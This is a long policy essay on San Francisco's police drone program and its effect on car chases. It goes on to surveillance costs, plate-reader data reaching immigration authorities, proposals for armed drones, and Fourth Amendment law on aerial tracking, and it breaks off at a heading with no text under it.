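Pursuits fell from 30 in January 2025 to 9 in December, while drone flights multiplied. Police credit tracking for some of the drop. SFPD's *San Francisco Police Department Real-Time Investigation Center*, a 2025 announcement about the office where officers fly drones and search camera networks, claims that the center's staff prevented "numerous" pursuits by following suspects at a distance, but gives no number.

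Some flights did work this way. ABC7's reporters watched an operator follow a stolen minivan for several blocks until the driver parked and undercover officers moved in. In another case, a driver parked and walked off, believing he had outmaneuvered a marked patrol car, and officers arrested him with a drone overhead. Police might well have chased either driver under the new rule.

But two-thirds of the fall came between January and February 2025, when the department was flying drones fewer than 100 times a month. On February 9, police tried to stop a stolen Audi at a shopping mall. The driver fled, and about half an hour later the car crashed through the outdoor seating of a sports bar in the Mission District, sending six people to the hospital. Bill Scott, then the police chief, acknowledged that the old policy would not have allowed the chase. A city supervisor demanded an explanation,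 and a police commissioner, Max Carter-Oberstone, asked why police had not used a drone instead of patrol cars.

Scott answered that the department's six drones couldn't keep pace with a chase like that one, and that it had ordered 22 more. Before the vote, he had told the Police Commission that drones were most effective "either in a low-speed pursuit, or post pursuit." By "post pursuit" he meant the foot chase that often follows.

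Speed may not have been the only problem. The mall and the bar are less than four miles apart in a straight line, which a 42-mph drone can fly in under six minutes. The car took half an hour, so it either took a long route or moved slowly for much of the time. With launch sites across the city and an operator ready, police might have found it again after losing it.

From February through September, chases stayed at about 13 a month. There were 14 in May, when drones flew 169 times, and 14 in August, when they flew to only 94 incidents, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025). This is consistent with drones having little effect on chases. Then from October through December, police chased only 21 drivers, compared with 39 at the earlier pace. Chance alone would rarely cause a drop that large.

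This second decline is the best evidence that drones helped. By the autumn the fleet had grown from 6 to 63, and a $9.4 million donation from the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs and a police charity was paying for more launch sites. But many of the new flights in late 2025 were for training, and drones weren't the only new tool. By the department's count in the 2025 announcement, drones had assisted in 43 of the center's first 500 or so arrests and license plate readers in 207. If all 43 of those drone-assisted arrests had replaced chases, drones would have prevented about 13 collisions at the 2025 rate, but plate readers may have prevented more.

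Falling crime also explains some of the decline in chases. Kafton reported that crime dropped 25 percent in 2025, which by itself would have cut chases from 30 a month to about 23. A police spokesman told the Chronicle that drones were contributing directly to the drop in crime. If so, they also helped prevent chases by reducing crime. But *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), by the local political group GrowSF, dates the sharp fall in break-ins to September 2023, eight months before the first drone flight, and credits a campaign against organized theft crews.

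Car break-ins fell 57 percent in San Francisco in 2024, compared with 17.7 percent across California, according to GrowSF's *Targeted Policing Helped Drive Car Break-Ins to a 22-Year Low* (2026). However, drones flew only dozens of times a month for most of that year.

Crime figures by district don't show a benefit from drones either. Flights were concentrated in the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin. From 2024 to 2025, serious crime fell by 19 to 39 percent at seven of the eight stations with figures for both years, with the smallest fall in the Mission. It rose 30 percent at the eighth, Southern Station, which covers South of Market. This is no reason to think drones increase crime, because police send them where crime is worst, and a jump in one district while the others improve may reflect a change in recording.

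Two other explanations for the drop don't involve aircraft. Commanders may have become more cautious after the Super Bowl crash. New York's chases fell by about three-quarters as soon as its police commissioner tightened the rule, so supervisors could easily produce a drop of this size. Or drivers may have learned in January that San Francisco police now chase, and started pulling over. If chases deter fleeing, the number of chases should spike and then decline, which is roughly what happened.

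The looser rule almost certainly caused the rise in chases, and drones probably contributed to the fall in the last three months of 2025. Drones may have kept the new rule from doing more harm, but police were still chasing about seven drivers a month in that period, three times as many as before 2023, when neither change was in place.

### The Berkeley review

When police in neighboring Berkeley wanted a drone program, the city's Police Accountability Board asked UC Berkeley's Criminal Law & Justice Center to review the idea. The review, which Maftah presented in February 2026, recommended against the program, based partly on San Francisco's record. San Francisco police had flown 78 percent of their drone missions for property crimes, which the review contrasts with emergencies.

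That contrast is a little unfair, since a burglary can be under way when the drone takes off. Most of the new chases also begin with property crimes. In 2025, about 62 percent of San Francisco's pursuits began with a property offense, mostly a stolen car. A department would therefore fly drones mainly to property crimes whether it was using them to replace chases or to catch more thieves.

The review also compared clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by an arrest. It checked whether, after drones arrived, these rates improved faster for crimes where police often used drones than for crimes where they rarely did. The changes below are in percentage points.

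| Crime | Drone use | Change, 2023 to 2024 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | High | +3.4 | +7.1 | +3.7 |
| Assault | High | +4.3 | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| Burglary | High | +2.2 | +3.9 | +1.7 |
| Rape | Low | +0.8 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Arson | Low | −1.6 | +17.9 | +19.5 |
| Larceny | Low | +4.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 |

On average, the improvement sped up by 0.6 points for high-drone crimes and by 5.9 points for low-drone crimes. The review's summary says the high-drone crimes "underperformed," but arson accounts for the whole gap. Its clearance rate jumped from 9.2 to 27.1 percent, which can happen easily with a rare crime. Without arson, the low-drone average is −0.9, and the high-drone crimes are 1.5 points ahead. Because the result changes sign when one small category is dropped, it doesn't support either side.

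The groups are also poorly chosen. Stolen vehicles are the most common reason for a drone flight in San Francisco but are in neither group. Car break-ins are among the top five reasons, but standard crime statistics count them as larceny, which the review treats as a crime with little drone use. The "pre-drone" comparison runs into 2024, when drones flew from May onward.

Even a perfect comparison might not have detected a benefit, because drones were used in too few cases. San Francisco's stations recorded about 27,000 serious crimes in 2025. If drones had solved 200 that police would otherwise have missed, the overall clearance rate would have risen by 0.7 percentage points, and the rate for assault changed by several times that amount for other reasons. According to the review, its comparison is descriptive and can't establish cause. It is reasonable to conclude that San Francisco has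 not demonstrated a benefit, but not that drones failed.

### What did the flights replace?

Clearance rates wouldn't show whether drones replaced chases. A rough upper limit on the share of flights that did so is more useful. Suppose that without drones, police would have kept chasing 30 drivers a month, the highest figure on record, and that by February 2026 drones had replaced all of those chases. At one flight per chase, that would account for 30 of the month's 600 flights, or 5 percent. If the 600 included as many training flights as the month before, the share of the remaining flights would be 9 percent. A long chase might take several flights, but most flights must have had another purpose.

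Many flights accompanied officers who were going to the scene anyway. The republished log lists 50 flights from late February through June 2026, a small selection of the department's flights. Four were for reports of a person with a gun and four for robberies, which any department would send officers to. Eleven involved vehicles, including a stolen car and a traffic stop, and some of those drivers might have fled. Others were for missing people, fires and fights.

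At serious calls like these, a drone lets police watch more without necessarily dealing with more people. It may also make the encounter safer.

Some flights replaced a patrol visit. Montgomery County's pilots closed calls with nobody on the ground on about a fifth of their flights, and a draft of SFPD's *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) would let operators do the same. The Police Commission approved new drone rules on October 14, 2026 (Kafton, 2026, *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*), and the department planned to start sending drones ahead of officers in South of Market that fall (Hopkins, 2026, *New eyes in SoMa skies*). Drones will probably replace more patrol visits, but the flight log has no field for recording when they do.

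Police also flew drones over public events, where the flights replaced neither a chase nor a response to a call. In the summer of 2024, they flew for more than five hours each over the Pride celebrations and a skateboarding event, and three times over the Outside Lands music festival. Operators logged such flights as a "command authorized special event," according to Gazetteer SF's *SFPD quietly deployed drones at Outside Lands*. Police told the Chronicle that the drones supported officers working there, and a crowd of that size does carry risks. But hardly anyone in those crowds was a suspect, and before 2024 the department had gone more than two decades without air support to watch such crowds.

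Such flights have since become harder to identify. Until September 2025, operators described the reason for each flight in their own words. The department then limited them to four categories, according to SFPD's *San Francisco Police Department Drone Flight Logs*: criminal investigation, training or test, major or critical incident, and fire or mutual aid. None of these is vehicle pursuit, although replacing pursuits was a main reason for having drones.

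Of the 50 flights in the republished log, operators labeled 45 "criminal investigation." They include flights for two missing people and a well-being check, and an 18-minute flight to a protest in Chinatown on April 11, 2026. Police had told the city's Department of Police Accountability, a civilian watchdog, that the drone unit "is not interested in using this tool to monitor First Amendment participants." Somebody may have committed a crime at the protest, but residents can't tell from the label.

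The log is also supposed to exclude incidents involving juveniles, so a flight like the one in Palm Springs, which followed a 15-year-old on a motorcycle, might never appear in it. Yet that flight would be a good example of what drones can do. *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) found that flight records were still vague and incomplete in November 2026.

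### How to test for net-widening

For 911 calls, a city can measure net-widening directly. It would need to compare similar calls on days when drones fly with calls on days when they don't. Suppose officers go to 80 of every 100 calls on days without drones. On days with drones, officers go to 70, and a drone alone handles another 20. The drones have spared people 10 visits, but police have now looked at 90 calls instead of 80. The number of extra calls is:

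net-widening = calls handled by drone alone − (officer visits without drones − officer visits with drones)

In this example it is 20 − (80 − 70) = 10, so half of the drone-only flights did not replace a visit. If officers went to 85 calls on drone days, because operators kept spotting things that seemed to need attention, it would be 20 − (80 − 85) = 25. Drones would then have both brought more incidents to police attention and added confrontations.

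Grounding drones at random would give a fairer comparison than relying on foggy days. The city's planned coin-flip trial could provide that comparison if police publish whether an officer went to each call. The trial won't help with chases, because studying those would require a log of every fleeing driver. Festival flights and surveillance by plainclothes teams aren't responses to calls, so the city would have to count them separately.

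| What a city would publish | What it would reveal | What San Francisco publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver who refuses to stop | Whether fewer drivers flee or police let more go | Only pursuits |
| Cancelled pursuits by month | Whether police now give up chases sooner | A yearly total |
| Arrests after pursuits | Whether fewer chases mean fewer arrests | Missing from the 2025 report |
| Case numbers of pursuits | Which chases had a drone overhead | Case numbers for most flights, none for pursuits |
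| Whether an officer also went | Whether the flight replaced a visit | Nothing |
| Flights that began without a call | How much watching replaced nothing | Four broad labels |

The missing arrest figures are an oversight the city could fix at once, because SFPD's *Department General Order 5.05 "Emergency Response and Pursuit Driving" Update Packet #117* requires the department to report them every year. The figures matter because San Francisco police used to catch the suspect in only 39 percent of chases, compared with 56 percent statewide, by Mission Local's count. At that rate, a drone that finds the parked car an hour later could plausibly lead to more arrests than a chase.

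The watchdog asked the department for regular reports on how well the drones work, like those it already makes on pursuits. SFPD declined, arguing that the monthly flight logs "demonstrate the program's utility," and added that its research office was evaluating drones with outside academics. The logs alone can't show how useful the drones are, but almost 88 percent of the flights have a case number. If the department published the case numbers of its 156 pursuits from 2025, anyone could match them to the flight logs and see how many of those chases had a drone overhead and how they ended.

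## Does cheap tracking shift power from the public to the state?

San Francisco police could fly more than 600 drone missions in a month because each one took little more than a pilot at a desk. Following people used to take far more work, and critics of police surveillance think that work protected the public. To follow somebody secretly for days, police needed a team of officers. Few departments had teams to spare, so detectives followed only people they strongly suspected of something serious. No law set that limit, and now that cameras, transmitters and software do most of the tracking, police can follow many more people for weaker reasons.

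Justice Samuel Alito gave the best-known version of this argument in 2012, in a Supreme Court case about police tracking a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical."

### What it costs to follow someone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the cost of following one driver around the clock. They priced a federal agent's time at $50 an hour and added fuel and service fees. Following a driver covertly through a city takes about five cars, four to cover the directions the driver might take and a fifth to move ahead if the driver does something unexpected.

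| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert team in five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Two agents in one car | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Two agents following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over four weeks, the five-car team costs 770 times as much as the GPS device, and nearly all of the difference is labor. Two agents spend an hour attaching the device and an hour removing it, and nobody has to follow the car. Radio beepers saved much less, because two agents still had to drive within a few miles of the target. Bankston and Soltani propose that a tracking method should trigger new legal limits once it cuts the cost tenfold. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but GPS far exceeds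 it, while the beeper falls well short.

Their figures leave out the price of equipment. That makes sense for a detective deciding whether to follow one more person, since the department has already paid for the device, but the price can still stop a city from buying a system at all. Baltimore's police commissioner, for example, doubted that taxpayers would pay for the planes. Donations weaken this limit. Private donors paid for Baltimore's flights and much of San Francisco's drone expansion, and the Los Angeles City Council recently approved a donation of more than $2 million for police drones and other equipment, according to LAist's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds during protests* (2026).

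At $50 an hour, a pilot flying one drone costs less than a fifth as much as the five-car team. A pilot supervising four drones costs $12.50 an hour per target, or less than a twentieth as much. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, has demonstrated how two officers could run eight drones while software followed people of interest, according to The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026). But because of limited battery life, watching one parked car continuously can take three drones. Drones make it cheap to follow somebody for an hour, and GPS devices and plate readers do the same for month-long tracking.

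### When software traces the dots

Baltimore's analysts needed at least two hours to trace one hour of a person's movements. At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, that is at least $100 per hour of tracking, about the same as two agents in a car. The planes let police retrace someone's past movements, which agents in a car can't do, but they didn't make tracking one person much cheaper.

The labor of tracing people also protected everyone whom police were not investigating, because the company had images of everybody but only enough staff to examine a few. If a tenth of Baltimore's 586,000 residents were outdoors in a given hour, 30 full-time analysts would have needed about two years to trace that hour for all of them.

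Software could remove that protection. If it traced the dots and an analyst spent five minutes checking each hour of tracking, the cost would fall to about $4. If it traced every dot in advance, following one more person would cost almost nothing. Plate readers already work much like this. Flock Safety's cameras scan 20 billion vehicles a month, according to The Flaw, a legal magazine, and the company's software alerts officers to matches within seconds.

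Tracking software for aerial images still loses cars and confuses similar ones, so an automated version of Baltimore's program would, for now, produce many false trails. Plate readers also make mistakes. *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes an Arkansas case in which a plate reader wrongly flagged a couple's car as stolen, and police detained them at gunpoint with their baby in the car. If one scan in a million led to a false alert, 20 billion scans a month would produce 20,000 false alerts. Some of those alerts would cause confrontations that officers would not otherwise have started.

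### Did anyone vote for it?

Some cities have voted for the technology. In San Francisco, 54 percent of voters support the city's drones, and the New Orleans city council voted 4 to 3 in June 2026 to expand police drones in the French Quarter. The claim that technology removes the old limit without any vote is therefore too strong.

But a vote to buy drones doesn't settle how much police will use them. The LAPD made 3,030 drone flights for calls and 480 for high-risk operations from June through December 2025. It passed that combined total in the first four months of 2026, raising the monthly rate by at least 75 percent, and it did not have to renew the program's approval for each extra flight. As pilots learn to supervise more drones at once, flights can keep rising without more staff.

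Elected officials may also have poor information when they vote. In April 2026 a council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked Flock whether its system created maps showing where a vehicle had been over time. The company's chief information security officer said it did not. *Flock Lied About its ALPR technology. What Else Has It Lied About?* (Marlow and Stanley, 2026) uses the exchange to argue that the company misleads local governments. The law review article *Policing's Information Problem* describes a broader problem, in which officials defer to the police because they lack the information to judge how well policing works.

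A city can deliberately make tracking harder. Berkeley's proposed drone policy allowed only 13 emergency uses and required the watch commander, the police chief and the city manager to approve each one, according to UC Berkeley's Criminal Law & Justice Center (CLJC). Getting three approvals takes officers time, as assembling a team of cars once did. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose a more general limit, a cap on how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. Police would then have to prioritize cases even if each search were free.

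### Who lives under the flight paths

WIRED analyzed 10,000 flights by Chula Vista's drones from July 2021 to September 2023 and found that their flight paths led them to film poorer residents far more often than wealthier ones, and that about one flight in ten couldn't be tied to a specific call, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). The police say their drones respond to 911 calls and do not go looking for suspicious activity. Both accounts can be true, because a department that only answers calls will still film poorer neighborhoods more if those neighborhoods make more calls.

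The number of calls in a neighborhood can't explain all of its exposure to drone cameras, because drones also pass over people who have nothing to do with the call. Suppose a dock sends out ten drones a day in random directions, each filming a strip 400 feet wide on its way to a scene more than a mile away. A drone would film a home a quarter of a mile from the dock about every second day, and a home a mile away about every eighth day. People in the closer home would appear in four times as much footage, however little crime there is on their street. Keeping the camera on the horizon until the drone arrives, as Palm Springs police say they do, would avoid most of this filming. Comparing each neighborhood's hours of footage with its number of calls would show how much of the difference in exposure comes from the department's choices.

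Nicholas Shapiro, a UCLA researcher, found that Los Angeles County sheriff's helicopters flew lower where more of the residents were Black, according to the Los Angeles Times article *They say sheriff's helicopters buzz lowest over Black homes* (2023). Replacing helicopters with quieter drones might spare those residents a lot of noise, even if police filmed them more often.

### Drones over protests

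Los Angeles police launched drones at least 31 times over a January 31, 2026, protest against immigration raids and 32 times over a March 28 "No Kings" march against the Trump administration. John Wiseman, a software engineer, found the flights in the department's public data. At the March protest, drones began circling at 2 p.m., three and a half hours before police ordered the crowd to disperse, and flew until 9 p.m. Nine flights began before the order. Police arrested 75 people, 74 of them only for failing to leave.

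The police say they use drones over protests to look for specific suspects and to judge the size and behavior of a crowd. Detective Michael Hackman, who manages the drone program, told the city's police commissioners that officers had no interest in identifying peaceful marchers. He compared the drones to the lookouts and helicopters that police have long used. One of the March flights followed a report of someone throwing objects. Department policy bars officers from recording a protest to identify participants who are not breaking the law.

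The comparison with helicopters is fair for watching a crowd, and a drone overhead could let commanders keep officers back. But the promise not to identify people depends entirely on officers keeping it. Skydio advertises that the same model of drone can identify a person from more than 2,500 feet away, and the department keeps its recordings indefinitely. Hackman did not say whether officers recorded members of the crowd in March. Police outside Los Angeles also fly drones over protests. Texas state police flew 16 missions in response to the No Kings protests of October 2025 (Magill 2025, *Texas DPS Drone Missions over Protests Focused on Public Safety, Not Surveillance*).

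### Do people behave differently when police watch?

Critics worry that people will avoid protests, clinics or places of worship if they think police are filming, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The best-known study of this effect looked at online reading. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that Wikipedia's articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, lost readers after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government was monitoring the internet. Police filming may not have the same effect on where people go.

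The Los Angeles protests give no sign that drones strongly deterred people from marching. Thousands marched under the drones in January, and tens of thousands marched in March. But crowd counts leave out the people who stayed home, and immigrants without legal status have much more to fear from a camera than citizens do. Many marchers also may not have noticed the drones, in which case the drones couldn't have deterred them.

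People may also get used to surveillance. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that by ignoring small intrusions, the law leads people to accept larger ones, because legal protection depends partly on what people consider normal. If that is right, a study finding that residents behave just as before could mean either that drones do no harm or that residents have stopped expecting privacy.

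### When police data reaches immigration authorities

The argument that tracking shifts power to the state has stronger evidence on data sharing. Many cities bought plate readers to find stolen cars and missing people. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police were searching Flock's national camera network on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE had no formal contract for the system.

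Virginia's police and sheriffs' departments said they would not use their plate readers for immigration enforcement, but outside agencies connected to the same network made nearly 3,000 immigration-related searches of it in a year, according to a journalism center's findings in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE accessing Flock automated license plate reader cameras via local law enforcement*. California bans its police from sending plate data out of state, but its attorney general had to warn 20 departments that their systems were open to outsiders. Most of them seemed surprised, he told NPR (2025).

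New York police searched for some drivers who were suspected of no crime, entering reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)," according to *Flock Favors*, a report by S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance. A state law banned such cooperation from August 25, 2026, but the office enforcing the ban can act only on searches it can see. Officers elsewhere have typed "hehehe" and "LOL" as the reason for a search, an ACLU lawyer said in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026).

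ICE may not even need to run a search. Maass (2026) found in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* that many agencies let Flock compare passing plates with the FBI's lists of wanted vehicles, and that one of those lists targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. Officers can then get an alert showing where the car is at that moment.

Flock says that its pilot programs with two federal immigration agencies have ended, that ICE has no "direct access" to its platform, and that each police agency decides for itself whether to cooperate (NPR, 2026). In many places cooperation is official policy. *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that ICE has signed agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions. Residents who favor more deportations may welcome the use of plate readers for immigration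 enforcement. But Virginia's police departments had promised not to use them for that purpose, and California law already banned sending the data out of state, so residents there lost control over a matter they had been told was settled.

This evidence concerns plate readers, not drone video, but drones can also read plates. A recording that a department keeps indefinitely is available to whoever runs the department later.

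### Fewer stops and better records

The cost of surveillance once protected people from being followed, but not from being stopped, because an officer can pull over a driver in minutes on little more than a hunch. Supporters of tracking can therefore argue that under the old system, cost did little to limit the police practice that did the most harm, and that Black drivers suffered most of that harm.

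Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, compared police stops with speed-camera tickets in Chicago. They used phone location data to estimate the race of the drivers on each road. Where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers made up an average of 70 percent of police stops, according to UIC's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. Where half were white, white drivers made up less than 20 percent of stops. Camera tickets matched the mix of drivers much more closely, though Black drivers still got slightly more than their share.

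The comparison is imperfect because officers recorded the race of drivers they stopped, while the researchers had to infer the race of ticketed drivers from the census tract of their address. Officers also make stops for many reasons, while cameras only catch speeding. Those differences could explain part of the gap, but the gap is large. Drones would not necessarily close it, because a pilot still chooses whom to follow, and police can send a drone as easily as a patrol car when a caller finds a Black stranger suspicious.

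Tracking can also leave better evidence of what officers did. Dash camera video contradicted the account of the deputy who chased the Honda that killed Philip and Precious Nievas in San Jose. The searches for ICE came to light because the plate-reader system logs them, whereas an officer who looked out for a car as a favor would have left no record. But police control most of these records. According to The Marshall Project, Chula Vista publishes its drones' flight paths but refused a request from the journalist Art Castañares, who wanted a month of video to check that police were not spying on residents. A state appeals court later rejected the city's claim that all the video was exempt from disclosure.

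### What speed cameras can and can't prove

The best evidence that machines can enforce the law safely without any contact comes from New York's speed cameras. The city switched on about 2,000 of them at different times between 2014 and 2023. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) uses records of 700,000 collisions to compare streets that had just gained a camera with streets that had not. Collisions near the cameras fell by about 5 percent a month, which compounds to 30 percent over seven months, and injuries fell by 16 percent over the same period.

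Rutgers University's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* (2025) acknowledges that the cameras stood only in school zones and that the data included only crashes reported to police. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports that a separate study of the city's cameras from 2019 to 2021 found a smaller drop in crashes of 14 percent. Even a 14 percent drop is impressive for a measure that involves no police stop.

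Speed cameras save lives because drivers learn that they are there and slow down, but a drone following a fleeing driver works best when the driver doesn't notice it. So the New York results are not evidence that drones prevent crashes.

Speed cameras also leave much less to human judgment than drones do. Each camera enforces one rule in one place, and the owner of a speeding car gets a ticket in the mail. State lawmakers set the limits. According to New York City, a 2019 law allowed cameras in 750 school zones on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. In 2022 state lawmakers openly approved running them around the clock. A drone pilot can follow any person for many reasons, and most departments write their own rules.

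The comparison works better for traffic stops than for chases. Most of New York's pursuits in 2024 began at a traffic stop, and a driver ticketed by mail has no officer to flee from. Cameras could therefore prevent some chases without following anyone. But mailed tickets don't reach drivers with fake plates, who are among the people police most want to catch. And if a city kept a record of every car that passed, including those obeying the limit, its speed cameras would work as plate readers, with all the problems the ICE searches revealed.

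### Will the drones stay unarmed?

The case for tracking as a gentler kind of policing depends on drones only watching. In 2022, the AI ethics board of Axon, the company that makes the Taser, voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of Taser-equipped drones, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video.

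Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on June 6. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to constant surveillance, doubted that Taser-armed drones could stop mass shootings, and said the company had broken its promise to consult them. Axon halted the project the same day, according to Balsamo's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022). The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

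The idea has since returned. According to EFF, a company called Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for the fall of 2026, using drones that could crash into a gunman or spray irritants. Skydio, which said in 2020 that it would not put weapons on its drones, has also softened its position. In June 2026 Bry said it was not the company's place to tell the military what to do with its drones. His remark was not about the police, but Skydio makes many of their drones.

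That same month, New Orleans police had a drone manual on their website that allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval. The 2024 manual had banned them outright. After activists noticed the change and began calling council members, a new version restored the ban. The police called the permissive text an early draft and said they would not arm drones, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. A federal aviation rule already prohibits drones from carrying dangerous weapons. Still, a department manual can change with far less public notice than a law.

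An armed drone could save a life if it replaced a police bullet, which is presumably why four members of Axon's board supported the small trial. But police might also use it on people they would otherwise have talked to or waited out. Matthew Guariglia of EFF argues that officers would find force much easier to use if it took only the press of a button. San Francisco's use of unarmed drones gives some reason for concern, since the city bought them partly to replace chases and then flew most of them for other purposes.

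### Is it a harm to be watched if nobody stops you?

In the hypothetical town, drones prevented six crashes, but police also watched 300 people they would otherwise have left alone. Some supporters would say those 300 people lost nothing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a similar disagreement over Flock cameras in 2026. Lehman, who defends the cameras, suggests they will eventually keep people out of the criminal justice system. His critic asks him to imagine one pointed at his own house, recording his deliveries, his dog walks and when his children leave for school. Even if his home were never burgled, the government would know how his family lives.

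The ICE searches show that stored data can lead to an arrest long after police collected it, so even someone who cares only about stops and arrests should count some of the harm of surveillance. Deleting the data quickly would reduce that harm, and S.T.O.P. wants New York to erase plate records after 48 hours.

Deleting the footage wouldn't settle the disagreement, though. San Francisco police filmed a young person in headphones alone on a roof while looking for a prowler. Suppose the pilot had seen there was no prowler and flown away, and nobody had saved the video. A supporter would say the drone did no harm and spared the young person a visit from armed officers. Zac Dillon of the San Francisco Public Defender's Office would disagree. In ABC7's *SFPD credits surveillance drones with aiding crime decline* (2026), he said people have a right to be out in a park "and not think you are being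 monitored." Better data on crashes and arrests can't resolve that dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the filming did any harm.

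## Which legal limits apply, and would they hold?

The US Constitution gave the young person on the San Francisco roof little or no protection from the drone, and it gives a fleeing driver little more from an officer who rams the car. Both cases fall under the Fourth Amendment, which bars "unreasonable searches and seizures." Stopping a car by force is a seizure, so an officer has to be able to justify it. Watching somebody may not be a search, and if it isn't, police need neither a warrant nor a reason.

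### Ending a chase by force

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for a Georgia deputy who had ended a chase by pushing his cruiser's bumper into the back of Victor Harris's car. Police had clocked Harris, who was 19, at 73 mph in a 55-mph zone, and he fled for almost ten miles, at times above 85 mph. The crash paralyzed him. The justices weighed the danger to Harris against the danger he posed to other people on the road and found the deputy's choice reasonable.

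Harris argued that police could have protected everyone by ending the chase. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that a driver who sees patrol cars drop back may not slow down, and that a duty to let reckless drivers go would reward recklessness. His first point was a guess about behavior, and GPS tag records suggest it is wrong about most drivers but right about a dangerous few. Neither point applies when a department can drop back and still keep the driver in view.

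Later rulings gave officers more latitude to use force. In *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), the justices unanimously sided with officers who had fired 15 shots at a car after a chase that began over a broken headlight. The driver and his passenger died. In *Mullenix v. Luna* (2015), the Court shielded a Texas trooper from a lawsuit after he shot at a fleeing car from an overpass and killed the driver, although other officers had already laid spike strips just beyond the bridge.

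The families of bystanders and passengers killed in a chase have an even weaker federal claim. Under *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), they must generally show that the officer meant to cause harm unrelated to making an arrest. State law may help them, but California, for example, protects police agencies from many such lawsuits if they adopt a written pursuit policy and train their officers in it.

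Courts don't generally require officers to choose the least forceful option, so ramming a car doesn't become illegal just because the police own a drone. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) may help injured drivers a little, because the Supreme Court unanimously told judges to consider everything that led up to a use of force, not only the final seconds. A lawyer could now argue that ramming was unreasonable because a drone was already overhead, but the Court has not ruled on that argument.

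### What police may see from the air

In two cases from the 1980s, the Supreme Court held that police observation from the air was not a search, because anyone could legally have flown there and looked down. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police flew a private plane at 1,000 feet over a fenced backyard and saw marijuana plants. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof.

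Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who cast the deciding vote in *Riley*, considered the slightly different question of whether the public often flies at the height the police used. Hobbyists are now allowed to fly drones up to 400 feet, so a police drone at 200 feet would probably pass her test, and it would pass more easily as more people fly drones.

Aerial surveillance by police can still be illegal. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that agents needed a warrant to measure a house's heat from the street with a thermal imager. Police would probably also need one to point a drone's heat-sensing camera at a home. State courts can set stricter limits under their own constitutions. In 2024, Alaska's highest court ruled that police need a warrant to photograph the area around a home from a plane using a zoom lens.

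### When tracking becomes a search

The Supreme Court also held at first that following a car on public roads was not a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help them tail a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Court found that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements. But the justices left open whether different rules would apply if technology allowed much more thorough surveillance.

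In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The Court ruled that attaching the device to the car was a search because it physically intruded on the suspect's property. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that tracking him for that long invaded his privacy. Justice Alito, who wrote one of those opinions, thought short-term tracking was acceptable and four weeks was clearly too long, but he did not say where the line fell.

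On that reasoning, firing a GPS tag onto a fleeing car is a search. It would usually be reasonable, because the officer has just watched the driver flee and has no time to get a warrant. Tagging the car is more clearly a search than filming a whole city from a plane, even though the tag tracks only one suspect.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the idea to records that police had not collected themselves. The Court held, 5 to 4, that getting seven days of a suspect's phone locations from a wireless company was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that such records let police retrace anyone's past movements, not just those of people already under suspicion. But he also wrote that the ruling did not call into question ordinary tools such as security cameras, and courts have since disagreed about which tools are ordinary.

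### The Baltimore ruling

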